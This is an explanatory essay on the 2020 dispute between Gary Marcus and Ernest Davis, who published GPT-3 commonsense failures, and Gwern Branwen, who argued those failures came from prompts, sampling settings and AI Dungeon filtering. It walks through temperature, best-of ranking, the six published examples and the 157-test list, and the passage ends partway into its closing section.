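# Gwern's 2020 re-test of Marcus and Davis's GPT-3 failure cases

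## How GPT-3 was prompted and sampled in 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts text, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. That August, in the MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis printed six passages that the model had continued badly and argued from them that it did not understand the world. The writer Gwern Branwen re-ran failures of this kind with different wordings and settings, often got better results, and argued that the testing was at fault. Much of the dispute is about how testers got text out of the model.

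Marcus is a scientist, entrepreneur and professor emeritus at New York University, and headed Robust.AI at the time. Davis is a professor of computer science at the same university and wrote a book on representing commonsense knowledge in computers. Newsweek's *OpenAI Text Generator GPT-2 Creates Video Game Walkthrough* describes Gwern as a technology writer and researcher. He had already helped train GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to produce chess moves.

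OpenAI (2020) opened GPT-3 to outsiders on 11 June as a private beta, a trial for which people had to apply. Its programme for academics started with "a very limited number of researchers" and drew tens of thousands of applicants. Gwern got access and worked with the model directly from June. Marcus and Davis asked repeatedly for access but did not get it, which they called a serious breach of scientific ethics. A colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests for them, and they wrote that this arrangement limited them to fewer examples than they would have liked. Many other people used the model through a computer game called AI Dungeon.

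### A model that continues text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI built GPT-3. The model has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trained it only to predict the next token from the ones before it. Filtered web pages made up 60% of the training mix, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and a more selective set of web pages.

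In the summer of 2020, GPT-3 was a base model, meaning that OpenAI had not given it instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model treat a user's text as a request to be answered. It took the user's text, called a prompt, and added more text, called a completion. A prompt ending in a question mark might be the start of a quiz, a joke, an exam paper or a page of dialogue in a novel, where the next line is not always an answer.

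OpenAI's own results show how much GPT-3's scores depended on the prompt, even with the model's parameters unchanged. The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage. As Brown and colleagues point out, a base model has no indication that exactly one word must follow, so it assigns some probability to longer continuations that would also make sense. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no worked examples in the prompt and 86.4% with several examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, though it did slightly worse with one example than with none. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, its score rose from 14.4% without examples to 41.5% with many.

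The prompt affects style in the same way. For a July 2020 blog post, *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, the blogger asked for the opening of a story with an invented title and author, and varied only the line above them. One version introduced an award-winning short story, and another a story from fanfiction.net, a site for amateur writers. The blogger printed five stories for each version, without selection. The sentences in the "award winning" stories were more literary, and the fanfiction stories had more spelling and grammar mistakes. Four of the 24 attempts produced something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice. The demonstration was small and judged by the person who ran it, but it fits what one would expect of a program trained to match the kind of document it is given, since sloppy openings tend to have sloppy continuations.

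### From prompt to completion

The software first splits the prompt into tokens. GPT-3 then computes a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and a formula turns those scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure picks one token. The software adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the completion reaches a set length or a stopping mark. The prompt and completion together could be at most 2,048 tokens long. The procedure never revises a token it has already added, so an unlucky early choice affects every later prediction.

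Apart from the prompt itself, the user's influence lies in how the sampling procedure picks. The main control is temperature, written T. If z_i is the model's score for token i, the probability of picking that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's probabilities stand as they are. Below 1 the likelier tokens gain at the expense of the rest: if only two tokens are in play, at 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.7 moves them to about 0.64 and 0.36, and a temperature of 0.5 to about 0.69 and 0.31. Above 1 the probabilities flatten out. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, and the software simply takes the likeliest token every time, so that the same prompt returns the same completion (bar tiny rounding differences between runs).

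Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With a top-p of 0.9 and tokens at 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, it keeps the first three. This matters because a long completion involves hundreds of picks, and thousands of very improbable tokens can add up to a real chance that one of those picks derails the text. Another setting, the frequency penalty, lowers a token's score according to how often it has already appeared, which discourages loops.

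Marcus and Davis (2020) list the settings used for their article in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, once at temperature 0 and once at the settings he preferred for his own work (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 and a frequency penalty of 0.5). The two completions could differ. For example, when a prompt described a child whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the moment of birth, the temperature 0 completion gave the birthplace as Barcelona and the other gave it as Tokyo.

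Their list does not mention the remaining control, best-of ranking. The software generates several complete continuations of the same prompt independently and returns the one to which the model gives the highest probability. By default it generates only one, so there is no ranking. Sources differ on the exact rule. OpenAI's documentation defines the best completion as the one with the highest log probability per token, which is an average. A user on the company's forum, in the thread *The Relationship between Best of, Temperature and Top P*, maintains that the software adds up the log probabilities, which amounts to ranking by the likelihood of the whole text, and Gwern described it that way too. Unlike the average, the sum favours short completions, since every extra token lowers it. The two rules pick the same winner when the candidates are of equal length.

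### Why temperature 0 can miss the likeliest sentence

To see what ranking can do, suppose a completion has two words and the first can only be A or B.

| First word | Its probability | Probability of its likeliest second word | Probability of the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

At temperature 0, the software picks A as the first word because A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, then picks the most likely word after A. It returns the same A sentence on every run, even though the B sentence is twice as probable. A is the more likely first word only because many different sentences begin with it, none of them very likely.

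If twenty completions are sampled at temperature 1, each has a 0.36 chance of being the B sentence. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.64^20, or about 99.99%. With five completions, the chance is still about 89%. If the B sentence appears, ranking by total likelihood will select it, because no other sentence in the example has a probability above 0.18. At temperature 0, all twenty completions would be identical, so ranking them would make no difference.

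Marcus and Davis describe temperature 0 as the setting at which GPT-3 returns "what it considers the most probable result". This is true of each next token, but the resulting sentence may not be the most probable one, so a tester who takes a wrong answer to be the model's most probable answer may be mistaken. OpenAI's researchers had guarded against this in their own tests. On multiple-choice questions they compared the probabilities of the listed answers instead of having the model generate text. For free-form answers they used beam search, which extends several partial completions at once and keeps the most probable ones, in this case four. Keeping two would be enough to find the B sentence in the invented example.

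Nothing in the example is based on GPT-3's behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the real model had this problem. Best-of ranking also picks the most probable answer, which is correct only if the model gives the correct answer more probability than the alternatives. But it doesn't rely on the tester's knowledge, whereas someone who reads twenty completions and keeps the right one adds their own knowledge to the result. Best-of ranking is part of the background to Gwern's rule that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge in a model but not its absence.

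### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types what the hero does and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton built the first version at a hackathon, and his company, Latitude, later moved the game to GPT-3 for paying players. In *AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade*, he called the new version Dragon and described it as "GPT-3 based", with fine-tuning on the game's own data. It cost $10 a month, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). The game gave people whom OpenAI had not admitted to the beta a cheap way to use GPT-3, and it let them type their own opening, including a question about physics or ethics.

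Walton wrote on Twitter on 2 August (nickwalton00, 2020) that the game was "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general" and gave reasons. Latitude had trained the model further on text adventures, which made it more likely to produce events common in them, such as attacks by strangers and poisoned drinks. The software also disabled certain tokens, trimmed the ends of completions and sent the model only the last thousand or so tokens of the story, about half of what GPT-3 could take in. A player could type a long set of instructions and examples without knowing that the beginning had been cut from the prompt. One user asked whether the game also added text around the player's input, but Walton's list of changes didn't cover that. Players also lacked best-of ranking, which matters much more for questions with a single right answer than for stories.

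The oddest difference was that the first reply to a custom prompt came from GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Latitude had arranged this to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service. Walton said that it affected a very small share of requests, since everything after the first reply ran on GPT-3. This was hardly noticeable to players, but a tester who pasted in a problem and stopped after the first reply saw no output from GPT-3. One subscriber complained in the same thread of having paid for the premium version specifically to get GPT-3.

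Summers-Stay obtained the six completions in the August article from GPT-3 itself, so none of this applies directly to them. But Marcus and Davis had used the game beforehand to choose which problems to send him.

### The order of events

- January 2020: Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Given four plates with one cookie on each, GPT-2 had put the total at 24, and Marcus took such answers as a sign that the system had no idea what it was talking about. *My Bet*, a later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts this as round one of Marcus versus GPT.
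- May 2020: OpenAI described GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.
- June 2020: The private beta opened, and Gwern began a long web page of experiments with the model. It started with poetry and parody and grew to include advice on prompts and settings and replies to critics.
- 22 August 2020: MIT Technology Review ran the article by Marcus and Davis, who posted the full list of 157 tests alongside it.

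## Marcus and Davis: fluent text without understanding

Many people who tried GPT-3 took its fluency as a sign of progress toward artificial general intelligence, a machine that can reason about any subject much as people do. Marcus and Davis doubted this in MIT Technology Review. They granted that the model wrote grammatical, idiomatic English and might be good for surreal fiction and perhaps some commercial uses. But they wrote that its grasp of the world was often so poor that "you can never really trust what it says".

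Marcus and Davis traced the weakness to GPT-3's training. They argued that a program trained only on text, as GPT-3 was, learns how people use words in relation to other words. That is enough to continue "So you drink it" with a likely sentence, without working out what would happen to someone who drank the thing in the glass. They compared the process to cutting and pasting on a huge scale, with variations. The completion is right only if the familiar wording happens to fit the situation, but it is just as fluent when it is wrong.

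Summers-Stay, who ran the tests, told Marcus and Davis that GPT-3 was like an improv actor who never breaks character and knows the world only from books. Such an actor fakes whatever he doesn't know, and nobody should take medical advice from him just because he plays a doctor.

A month earlier, Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) had made the broader argument that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". If they are right, no test result could show that GPT-3 understood anything. Marcus and Davis came to a similar conclusion about GPT-3 but supported it with specific failures, so their case depends much more on how good the tests were.

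### The same errors in GPT-2

Marcus made this case against GPT-2 before GPT-3 existed. In The Gradient, he treated the model as a test of the idea, associated with John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience with little built in. GPT-2 had almost nothing built in and an enormous amount of text to learn from, and in his view it failed. When told that a man came from Delphi, Greece, it gave his most likely language as Greek on one run, Latin on another and Coptic Arabic on a third. It correctly answered about 20.6% of a trial set of questions Marcus had compiled.

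In the same article, Marcus disputed OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's claim that predicting the next word perfectly would amount to understanding. He argued that people constantly understand sentences they would never have predicted, by working out what has happened and keeping track of it.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) argued that GPT-2 lacked an explicit record of the situation a story describes, updated as the story goes on. A person who hears that someone dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's and hasn't picked them up keeps track of where the clothes are, much as a video game tracks a character's location and possessions. GPT-2 gave the right kind of answer, a place or a number, but the wrong one. It completed the dry cleaner story with "at my mom's house", and when two of six frogs left a log and three joined, it put the total at seventeen.

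Marcus called such knowledge "pointillistic", meaning that it was right in many cases and wrong in others that look almost the same, with no good way to predict which. He expected the problem to last until developers combined neural networks with explicit knowledge, reasoning and internal models of the world.

In their August article, Marcus and Davis presented GPT-3 as confirmation. They wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit". That figure is a slip, since by Marcus's own numbers the training text had grown from 40 gigabytes to 450, about elevenfold. The number of parameters had grown a hundredfold. The slip doesn't affect their argument that a much bigger model still made the same kinds of mistakes, some of which OpenAI had reported itself. Brown and colleagues noted that GPT-3 sometimes contradicted itself or produced non sequiturs, and that it seemed to have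 special difficulty with "common sense physics", such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Yet it did well on some standard tests of the same subject.

### Testing through a colleague

When Marcus and Davis complained about the refusal, they pointed out that OpenAI had given journalists wide access to GPT-3. Nearly two years later, Marcus wrote in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had answered their 2020 request by promising them an invitation with "special priority". Brockman had said that fair criticism helps progress, but warned that the invitation would take time. It never came, and OpenAI opened the model to everyone in November 2021.

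Marcus and Davis had to go through Summers-Stay to use GPT-3, which limited what they could conclude. Someone with an account could change a word and try again within seconds, but Marcus wrote that there were limits to what they felt comfortable asking. He conceded that with so few tries, the best they could develop was "a pretty good hunch", and that any single example might turn out not to be solid.

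### The six published examples

In the first example, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you can't smell it because you have a bad cold, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis objected that the model seemed to treat grape juice as a poison, although the web has many cranberry-grape recipes and Ocean Spray sells the mixture. They thought GPT-3 produced this sentence because similar ones often follow stories worded this way.

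Their full list of tests contains better evidence for that explanation than the article did. Summers-Stay also ran the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of grape juice. At temperature 0, all three drinkers ended up in hospital, while the grape juice drinker died. If the model had taken into account how harmful each drink was, the grape juice should not have had the worst outcome. However, the story's wording may be partly responsible, since a story in which someone has a bad cold and can't smell their drink usually leads to a poisoning.

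The dining table example tests physical reasoning. You want to serve dinner in the living room, but the table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 suggested removing the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. Marcus and Davis object that the natural solutions are to tip the table on its side or take off its legs. Removing a door, they say, is rarely necessary and hardly worth the trouble for a dinner party, and anyone who did so would take it off its hinges. They add that sawing off the top half would achieve nothing, and that a table saw is part of a workbench and can't cut a door that is still standing.

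In the next case, a defence lawyer finds on the morning of a trial that his suit trousers are stained. His bathing suit, an expensive piece of French couture, is clean. In GPT-3's completion, the lawyer decides to wear it, and a bailiff escorts him to the courtroom. Marcus and Davis suspected that the phrase about the clean bathing suit had led the model to treat it as a real alternative. They wrote that no actual lawyer would consider it. The bailiff would probably keep him out, and if he got in, the judge might hold him in contempt.

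The dry cleaner question came from Marcus's work on GPT-2. Asked where the clothes were, GPT-2 had named a place, but GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis said GPT-3 had evaded the question and failed to keep track of an object's location.

Janet and Penny come from a 1972 doctoral thesis by Eugene Charniak. They are shopping for presents for Jack, and Janet says she will buy him a top. Penny tells her not to, because he already has one, and starts another sentence with "He will". The intended ending was "make you take it back". GPT-3 wrote "get a top", and then had Janet repeat that she would get him one. Marcus and Davis complained that the model had lost track, within a single sentence, of why Penny was objecting. They wrote that the problem was still beyond language technology nearly fifty years after Charniak's thesis.

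The list complicates that verdict. An earlier version of the prompt ended with "He will make you", and in one of two runs GPT-3 added "feel bad if you give him a top", which the authors marked as a success. They then reworded the prompt because they thought the original ending might be unfairly hard. GPT-3 failed both runs of the new version, which is the one the article used.

In the last example, a guest at a party stirs sugar into lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. GPT-3's explanation was that "it kept falling on the floor", and its next sentence was about a man who founded the Cremation Association of North America, with 145 locations. Marcus and Davis objected to both the wrong consequence and the irrelevant sentence after it.

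### The 157 tests

Marcus and Davis posted every run they had made on GPT-3, including repeats to correct typing errors. Nearly every prompt had one run at temperature 0 and one at Summers-Stay's own settings, which were more random. They graded the completions themselves, counting reasonable ones as successes, clearly unreasonable ones as failures, and nearly correct or barely possible ones as "flawed". There were 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed completions. Davis and Marcus later explained in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) that the 157 runs covered only about 80 distinct examples.

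The six published examples fared as follows, counting only the wording that the article used.

| Example | Temperature 0 | Summers-Stay's settings | Run in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice | Failure | Failure | Temperature 0 |
| Dining table | Failure | Success | Temperature 0 |
| Lawyer's bathing suit | Failure | Failure | Temperature 0 |
| Dry cleaner | Failure | No run | Temperature 0 |
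| Janet and Penny | Failure | Failure | Temperature 0 |
| Lemonade and cigarette | Success | Failure | Summers-Stay's settings |

At Summers-Stay's settings, GPT-3's answer to the dining table problem was to take the table apart. At temperature 0, it wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the lemonade glass. For each problem, the article printed only the failing run. It linked to the full list but did not mention the settings or the successful runs, so a reader who didn't follow the link had no reason to suspect that another run had gone better.

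These omissions weaken some of Marcus and Davis's claims more than others. If GPT-3 takes the table apart on one run and saws up the door on the next, it is unreliable, and printing both runs would have shown that clearly. But the failing run alone is poor evidence that the model lacked any understanding of how to get a table through a doorway.

Marcus and Davis did not break the totals down by setting, but their labels add up to 48 successes in 82 runs at temperature 0 (59%) and 23 in 75 at Summers-Stay's settings (31%). Some of this gap comes from the grading, because one stray sentence could turn a good start into a failure. In one story, a sack of potatoes is lying on top of the flour. GPT-3 correctly had the baker move the potatoes but then added that someone had stolen the butter, so Marcus and Davis marked the run as a failure. At temperature 0, the model tended to repeat itself instead,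 and they chose not to count that against it.

As a whole, the list fits Marcus's word "pointillistic" rather well. GPT-3 now answered the frog question correctly, with seven. But when asked how many trophies were on the shelf after someone with 15 sold five and added one, it answered 15, which the authors said "takes the shine off" the earlier success. It answered a question about jurors incorrectly when the prompt ended with an invisible extra space, and correctly once they removed the space.

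In a longer story, a hotel keeper warns a hiker that if she sees a big Masonic lodge, she has gone too far and is in Gloucester. The hiker later sees the lodge, and in both runs GPT-3 placed her in Gloucester. The authors counted one of these completions among the model's more impressive successes. But GPT-3 failed all eight runs of a problem about what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. Those runs covered four versions of the problem at two settings, so unlucky sampling is unlikely to explain the failures.

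### How the authors chose the problems

Marcus and Davis designed the problems to be hard for language technology. They then tested them on AI Dungeon and dropped every problem it answered reasonably, without keeping a record of them. They disclose this in the introduction to the list, but not in the article.

Without the missing record, it is impossible to calculate a failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 problems survived the filter and GPT-3 failed 40 of them. Its failure rate would be 40% if Marcus and Davis had dropped 20 other problems that it would have answered well, but 10% if they had dropped 320, and the published list would be the same either way.

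The filter was also strange. Nearly half of the runs on GPT-3 succeeded, although Marcus and Davis reported that the game had failed on these problems. That fits Walton's warning about using his game as a test. If Marcus and Davis judged a problem by the game's first reply, which came from GPT-2, they were filtering on GPT-2 rather than GPT-3.

Marcus and Davis acknowledged this in the list itself. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and the collection an account of "haphazard experiments". They also discouraged researchers from using it to measure progress, though they re-ran it themselves in 2022 on a newer model. The selection doesn't weaken the claim that GPT-3 made such errors, since one genuine case is enough to support it. But "never really trust" suggests something about how often a user would encounter these errors, which can't be estimated from the list.

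### Their answer to re-prompting

Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to point out that a different prompt often gets the right answer, and they gave an example by putting the grape juice story inside a multiple-choice exercise. They began the exercise by explaining that some actions have serious consequences while others are fine, and that the task was to identify the dangerous mixtures. They followed the story with two options, a dangerous mixture or a safe one, and the words "The correct answer is:". GPT-3 chose the safe mixture.

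Marcus and Davis wrote that an optimist would conclude that GPT-3 had the necessary knowledge and that the first wording had confused it. Gwern had already taken a similar position in *GPT-3*, writing that what matters is "whether any prompt works". Marcus and Davis answered that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. The person who rewrote the grape juice prompt already knew that the drink was safe and could stop as soon as the model gave that answer. Someone who needed to find out would have one answer in which the drinker dies and another in which the mixture is safe, and nothing in the model's output would show which to believe.

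The example is weak evidence for either side. With two options, a random guess would have been right half the time, and the article doesn't report repeating the exercise with bleach, which would have shown whether GPT-3 could tell the two drinks apart.

The reply makes a strong point about reliability. But Marcus and Davis went further and concluded that the model had "only the dimmest sense" of what its words meant. This conclusion follows only if a system that understood the story would get it right however the prompt was worded. A tester could check their claim about not knowing in advance by fixing one style of prompt beforehand and trying it on many problems whose answers the tester hasn't looked at.

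## Gwern: the failures came from the prompts and settings

Gwern agreed that GPT-3 often wrote nonsense but disagreed about the cause, because in his experience a better prompt or setting usually removed the error. On 18 July 2020, a member of the site MetaFilter copied one of his tweets into a discussion thread, *The GPT-3 in Your MFA*: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added in the tweet that when GPT-3 had failed him, he had nearly always found a prompt and settings that eventually worked, and that "the failure was mine". He had already come to this view, by trying to fix his own failed prompts, five weeks before Marcus and Davis published theirs.

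### The rule about sampling

"Sampling" here means generating completions from the model. If GPT-3 gives a correct answer that it was unlikely to get by chance, the answer must have come from the prompt or from what the model learned in training. A wrong answer has many more possible causes. Gwern lists a badly written prompt, too few worked examples and unsuitable settings. A tester can't blame a lack of knowledge until they have ruled these out.

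A right answer is stronger evidence of ability when it is harder to guess. Suppose a blind guess at six plus eight is right one time in twenty. A model that could only guess would get three or more right in ten tries about 1% of the time, so three right answers would be good evidence of some ability, even with seven wrong ones. On a question with two options, guessing would get three or more right in ten tries about 95% of the time, so the same score would be no evidence of ability.

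Gwern also complained about how people chose which completions to share. Enthusiasts could share the one good completion in a hundred as if it were typical. But he argued that a bad prompt or setting could make a normally reliable answer almost impossible to get, and that critics were even keener to share bad completions than fans were to share good ones.

### Hostile children and lizard people

Gwern compared testing GPT-3 to giving a child an IQ test. Psychologists learn to build rapport with the child first and to watch for signs that the child is angry, frightened, bored or new to the language. A child can easily fail an IQ test on purpose but is unlikely to do very well by accident, so a low score from a child who dislikes the psychologist is close to useless. Gwern called presenting such a score as meaningful "professional malpractice".

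The comparison still works even though GPT-3 had no feelings about its testers, because a base model can also perform below its ability. If a story has a foolish character, a good prediction of his next line is something foolish, even when the same model would give the right answer to another prompt.

His other comparison is with surveys. The blogger Scott Alexander calls the small share of people who will agree to anything on a questionnaire the "lizardman constant". Gwern's examples are the 4% who may agree that lizard people rule the earth, the 5% of atheists who believe in God, and the respondents who report having had a fatal heart attack. Some are bored or joking, others misread the question, and many make up bizarre explanations when researchers challenge them. Gwern pointed out that nobody takes such answers as proof that these people are "statistical pattern-matching machines".

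This is a good reply to anyone who treats one absurd completion as decisive. But people forgive the survey answers because they have plenty of other evidence that adults know what "fatal" means. Whether GPT-3 had any comparable understanding was in dispute, so the comparison can't settle it without examples of GPT-3 succeeding.

Gwern thought critics should ask whether the prompt was at fault and whether the settings suited the task, look at where the completion first went wrong, and try several approaches before announcing a failure. He accused some of using the first prompt that came to mind with arbitrary settings. This criticism is only partly fair to Marcus and Davis. They used two settings and reworded several prompts, but they list no runs with best-of ranking.

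### Marcus's GPT-2 examples on GPT-3

Gwern re-ran on GPT-3 the examples of GPT-2 failures that Marcus had published in January 2020. He put the results on his website, in the page of experiments he had begun in June, and later moved them to a companion page on nonfiction tasks. The re-test is evidence about whether a larger model still made the same errors. It can't show that Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 badly in August, since the January examples came from GPT-2.

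Another user tried the same kind of questions on GPT-3 and posted the whole transcript on an online forum, then found that Gwern had already done it "more thoroughly, and with the same results". The user's prompt introduced the physicist Stephen Hawking as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly, even when the questions are silly. GPT-3's Hawking correctly said that two plates with one cookie each hold two cookies in total, but he said that three such plates hold eight. GPT-3 then also wrote the questioner's next line, which objected that the total should be three, and Hawking agreed.

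The remaining answers were right. Three plates with two cookies each made six, an anvil would crush a foot, and drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle would kill you. Hawking also worked out which of two things was larger when the prompt compared each only with a third. The user concluded that GPT-3 had some common sense, though less than an adult has.

The eight-cookies example supports both sides. GPT-3 then produced the right total without any help, so it wasn't completely unable to do the sum. But anyone who relied on its first answer would have been misled about three cookies.

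A second forum member couldn't get GPT-3 to work out how many cookies are on four plates with two on each. The first member suggested presenting the problem as "Exercise 11", as in a textbook, and posted a completion with the correct total of eight. When the second member tried this in AI Dungeon, it took twenty attempts to get an eight, and most of the other attempts gave four. One success in twenty is about what guessing small numbers would produce. Because the same wording gave the two members such different results, a single posted completion, good or bad, is weak evidence of how often a prompt works.

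### The lawyer and the clean, expensive cat

Gwern suggested judging a prompt by imagining that a stranger had emailed it to you without explanation. You would have to work out whether it was a joke, spam or something else, and GPT-3 has no more to go on. He also recommended the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which say that speakers should be truthful, informative and relevant. Readers assume that a writer mentions a detail for a reason, so a model trained on what people write will tend to use an odd detail, even if the resulting story is silly.

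This is the basis of his diagnosis of the lawyer with the stained trousers. He discusses a variant in which the lawyer owns a clean, expensive cat instead of a clean, expensive bathing suit. If a story goes straight from the stained trousers to how clean and expensive the cat is, the reader expects the cat to play a part in what follows. A cat can't replace a pair of trousers, so it could only play a part in a comedy, and a comic continuation is therefore a good prediction. The original prompt works the same way, because it describes the bathing suit as stylish French couture and even names who gave it as a present.

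Marcus and Davis (2020) had also blamed the sentence about the clean bathing suit, so both sides thought GPT-3 had followed a hint in the prompt, but they disagreed about whether it should have. Marcus and Davis wanted the completion to describe what a real lawyer would do. Gwern expected a base model to write what would probably come next in that text, and few writers would describe the bathing suit at such length and then have the lawyer borrow trousers. *My Bet* later took a similar view of the prompt, saying that the story was "obviously leaning" toward the bathing suit.

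Gwern's explanation is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the completion alone, because a model that had learned nothing about courtroom dress could have written the same sentences. In the completion, the bailiff escorts the lawyer to the courtroom without commenting on his clothes, which is odd if GPT-3 was writing a comedy. A better test would put the same problem in a text where jokes are unlikely, such as a guide for new lawyers, and see whether GPT-3 still recommended the bathing suit.

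The same reasoning applies to the grape juice story, whose details lead the reader to expect a poisoning. A writer who knew that grape juice is safe might still end the story with a death, as a joke or a twist.

Some readers of the August article objected that nothing in the dry cleaner prompt calls for an answer. "I have a lot of clothes" is a possible next line if the speaker is rambling to himself.

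### Four usual causes of error

Gwern's rule of thumb was that GPT-3's mistakes usually had one of four causes: too little room for text, a poor prompt, the way the software splits text into tokens, or unlucky sampling. He would rule these out before considering the idea that language models could never do the task.

GPT-3 could take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it could not use the beginning of a long document when writing later parts. That may explain contradictions in long stories, but the six published prompts were only a few sentences each.

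According to Gwern, poor prompts lowered GPT-3's scores even in OpenAI's own tests. One of these, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did worse than chance on it in OpenAI's paper, but Gwern reports that better prompts can raise its score above 70%. He also cites Reynolds and McDonell, who found in 2021 that GPT-3 translated French to English better with no examples, just the labels "French" and "English", than with the ten example translations OpenAI had put in the prompt. Gwern attributes this to GPT-3 treating the ten examples as a narrative to continue.

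Some prompts also require GPT-3 to do too much at once. It does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a problem that needs several steps may be too hard to answer in a single word. Users found that it could solve some maths problems that it failed when it had to answer immediately, if the prompt led it through the steps in a dialogue.

The splitting of text into tokens mattered most for numbers and spelling. The software might treat 70710 as one token or split it in any of several ways, which makes it hard for a model to learn how digits behave. Commas limit each group to three digits. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Massimo Chiriatti had published an example of GPT-3's limits in which it answered 50000 when asked to solve x + 40000 = 100000. Gwern wrote the numbers with commas, used a low temperature and had the software pick the best of 20 completions, and GPT-3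 gave the correct answer, 60,000. He reports that it still got the equation wrong without the commas.

He had the same experience with a sum from Alan Turing's imaginary conversation with a machine, 34,957 + 70,764. With commas, a temperature of 0.15 and the best of 20 completions, GPT-3 correctly gave 105,721. Without commas, its answers were always wrong, and it gave them all low probabilities. Another user, Matt Brockman, tested thousands of sums and found that GPT-3 was right several times as often with commas.

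Brockman's result is an answer to Marcus and Davis's objection that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Putting commas in numbers is a fixed rule that a user can follow without knowing the answers to the sums. But the rule fixes a problem with how GPT-3 receives numbers, and there may be no equally simple rule for questions about dining tables or court dress.

For questions with one right answer, Gwern recommended either a single completion at a low temperature, which takes less compute, or the best of 20 completions at a high temperature, which works better. He warned that some of the failures people were sharing came from using temperature 0 and that sampling with ranking would have avoided them, but he didn't specify which. The dining table problem may be an example, since GPT-3 failed it only at temperature 0, but one success at the other settings isn't enough to tell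 how often it would have succeeded.

In the discussion where Gwern gave this warning, another participant objected that adding best-of ranking means testing a different algorithm, so different results are unsurprising. The participant suggested also keeping the rejected completions, to show how good the model is without ranking. This is reasonable, because Gwern's corrected sums show what GPT-3 could do with twenty tries, at up to twenty times the cost, and someone who took the first completion could expect worse results.

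### Filtering through AI Dungeon

Gwern used Marcus and Davis's filtering of problems through AI Dungeon as a cautionary example. He raised some of the same objections as Walton and added that a prompt written for one model may not work on another, even if the second is the first with further training. As evidence that the filter was poor, he noted that when Summers-Stay ran the game's failures on GPT-3 itself, "it solved half of them!"

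Davis and Marcus's totals support him, since 45% of the runs succeeded, or 55% if the flawed completions are included. Most problems had at least two runs, so the share of problems that GPT-3 solved at least once is probably higher. But the criticism doesn't excuse the runs that GPT-3 itself failed.

The game was an even worse test than Gwern had first thought. In May 2021, a user called Aurora examined the text adventures that Latitude had used to train its version of the model and found that they were much more poorly written than anyone had realised. Gwern concluded that this training had seriously damaged the model, which imitated bad writing unless a player first steered it toward something better. Marcus and Davis couldn't have known this in August 2020, and Walton had publicly warned about using the game as a test less than three weeks before their article came out.

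The forum user who questioned "Hawking" also seems to have used AI Dungeon. This matters less under Gwern's rule, because right answers from the game are still evidence of GPT-3's ability, while wrong answers prove little.

### Errors that Gwern accepted

Gwern didn't think that prompts and settings explained everything. He wrote that GPT-3 was good at satire, fiction and poetry but still struggled with common sense and with factual knowledge that people find effortless after childhood. He saw this as a new twist on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for computers, and vice versa. Even with poetry, he kept only about one completion in three to five once he had a good prompt, compared with one in 50 to 100 with GPT-2.

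Gwern also expected some failures to persist whatever the prompt. GPT-3 rhymed poorly, which he blamed on tokens because they hide how words are spelled and therefore how they sound. He predicted that no prompt would make it rhyme fluently, and he reports that users who tried to prove him wrong failed.

GPT-3 also did poorly on parity, the task of saying whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. Gwern looked at the probabilities GPT-3 gave the two possible answers, which ruled out unlucky sampling as the cause. The probabilities stayed almost equal no matter how many worked examples he added, so he found no sign that GPT-3 was learning the task. However, another user invented a notation that had GPT-3 go through the digits in pairs, and reported that it almost got the answer right.

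## Where the two sides part, and what later models showed

Gwern's rule gives a right answer far more weight than a wrong one. That makes sense only if the right answer wasn't luck, and re-prompting makes a lucky answer more likely because each new wording is another chance to guess. A model that guesses blindly between two options, as in the multiple-choice version of the grape juice story, has about a 97% chance of being right at least once in five wordings.

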